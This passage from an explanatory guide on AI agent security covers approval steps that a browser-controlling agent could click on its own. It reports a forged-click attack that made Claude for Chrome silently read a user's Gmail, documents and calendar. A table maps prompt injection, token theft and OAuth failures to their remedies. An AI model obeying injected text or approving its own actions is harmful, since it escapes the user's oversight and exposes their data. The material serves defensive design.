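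Zapier's solution depended on ChatGPT running separately from the user's browser. Many agents now operate the browser itself, with all the user's logins, so they could open Zapier's approval page and click the button. Other software can also forge a click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, started any of nine built-in tasks when it detected a click, without checking that the click was real. Researchers at Manifold Security showed that another installed extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, silently if the user had switched on a mode called "Act without asking".

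When an agent controls the browser, the user therefore needs to give approval somewhere the agent can't reach, such as on their phone or in an operating system prompt that requires a fingerprint. Each confirmation then takes more effort, which is another reason to ask for few of them.

### Which remedy addresses which failure

| Failure | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text adds an action, as in Rehberger's email attack | Better models make it rarer; CaMeL keeps the action out of the plan; per-call checks and confirmation can stop it | Short-lived or holder-bound tokens |
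| Outside text alters a detail of an action the user wanted, such as a payment's recipient | Per-call checks, if the operator knows the right values; CaMeL with a suitable policy; a confirmation that shows the detail | Narrower scopes, if the action is still permitted |
| A user obtains data they may not see, as in the salary example | A check against the user's own rights; token exchange, which tells the service who the user is | Better resistance to injection; CaMeL without a policy; asking that user to confirm |
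| Permitted calls add up to a forbidden result | Running totals; bans on particular combinations | Checks that consider one call at a time |
| An attacker's text arrives as the user's own request, as in AgentForger | Confirmation in a place the attacker and the agent can't control; limits on what new agents may do | CaMeL's separation of instructions from data |
| A thief copies a token, as in the Drift breach | Holder-bound and short-lived tokens; narrower scopes | Better models; CaMeL; confirmation inside the application |
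| Software links an account to the wrong person or application | Correct checks during the OAuth exchange; narrower scopes reduce the damage | Better models; CaMeL |
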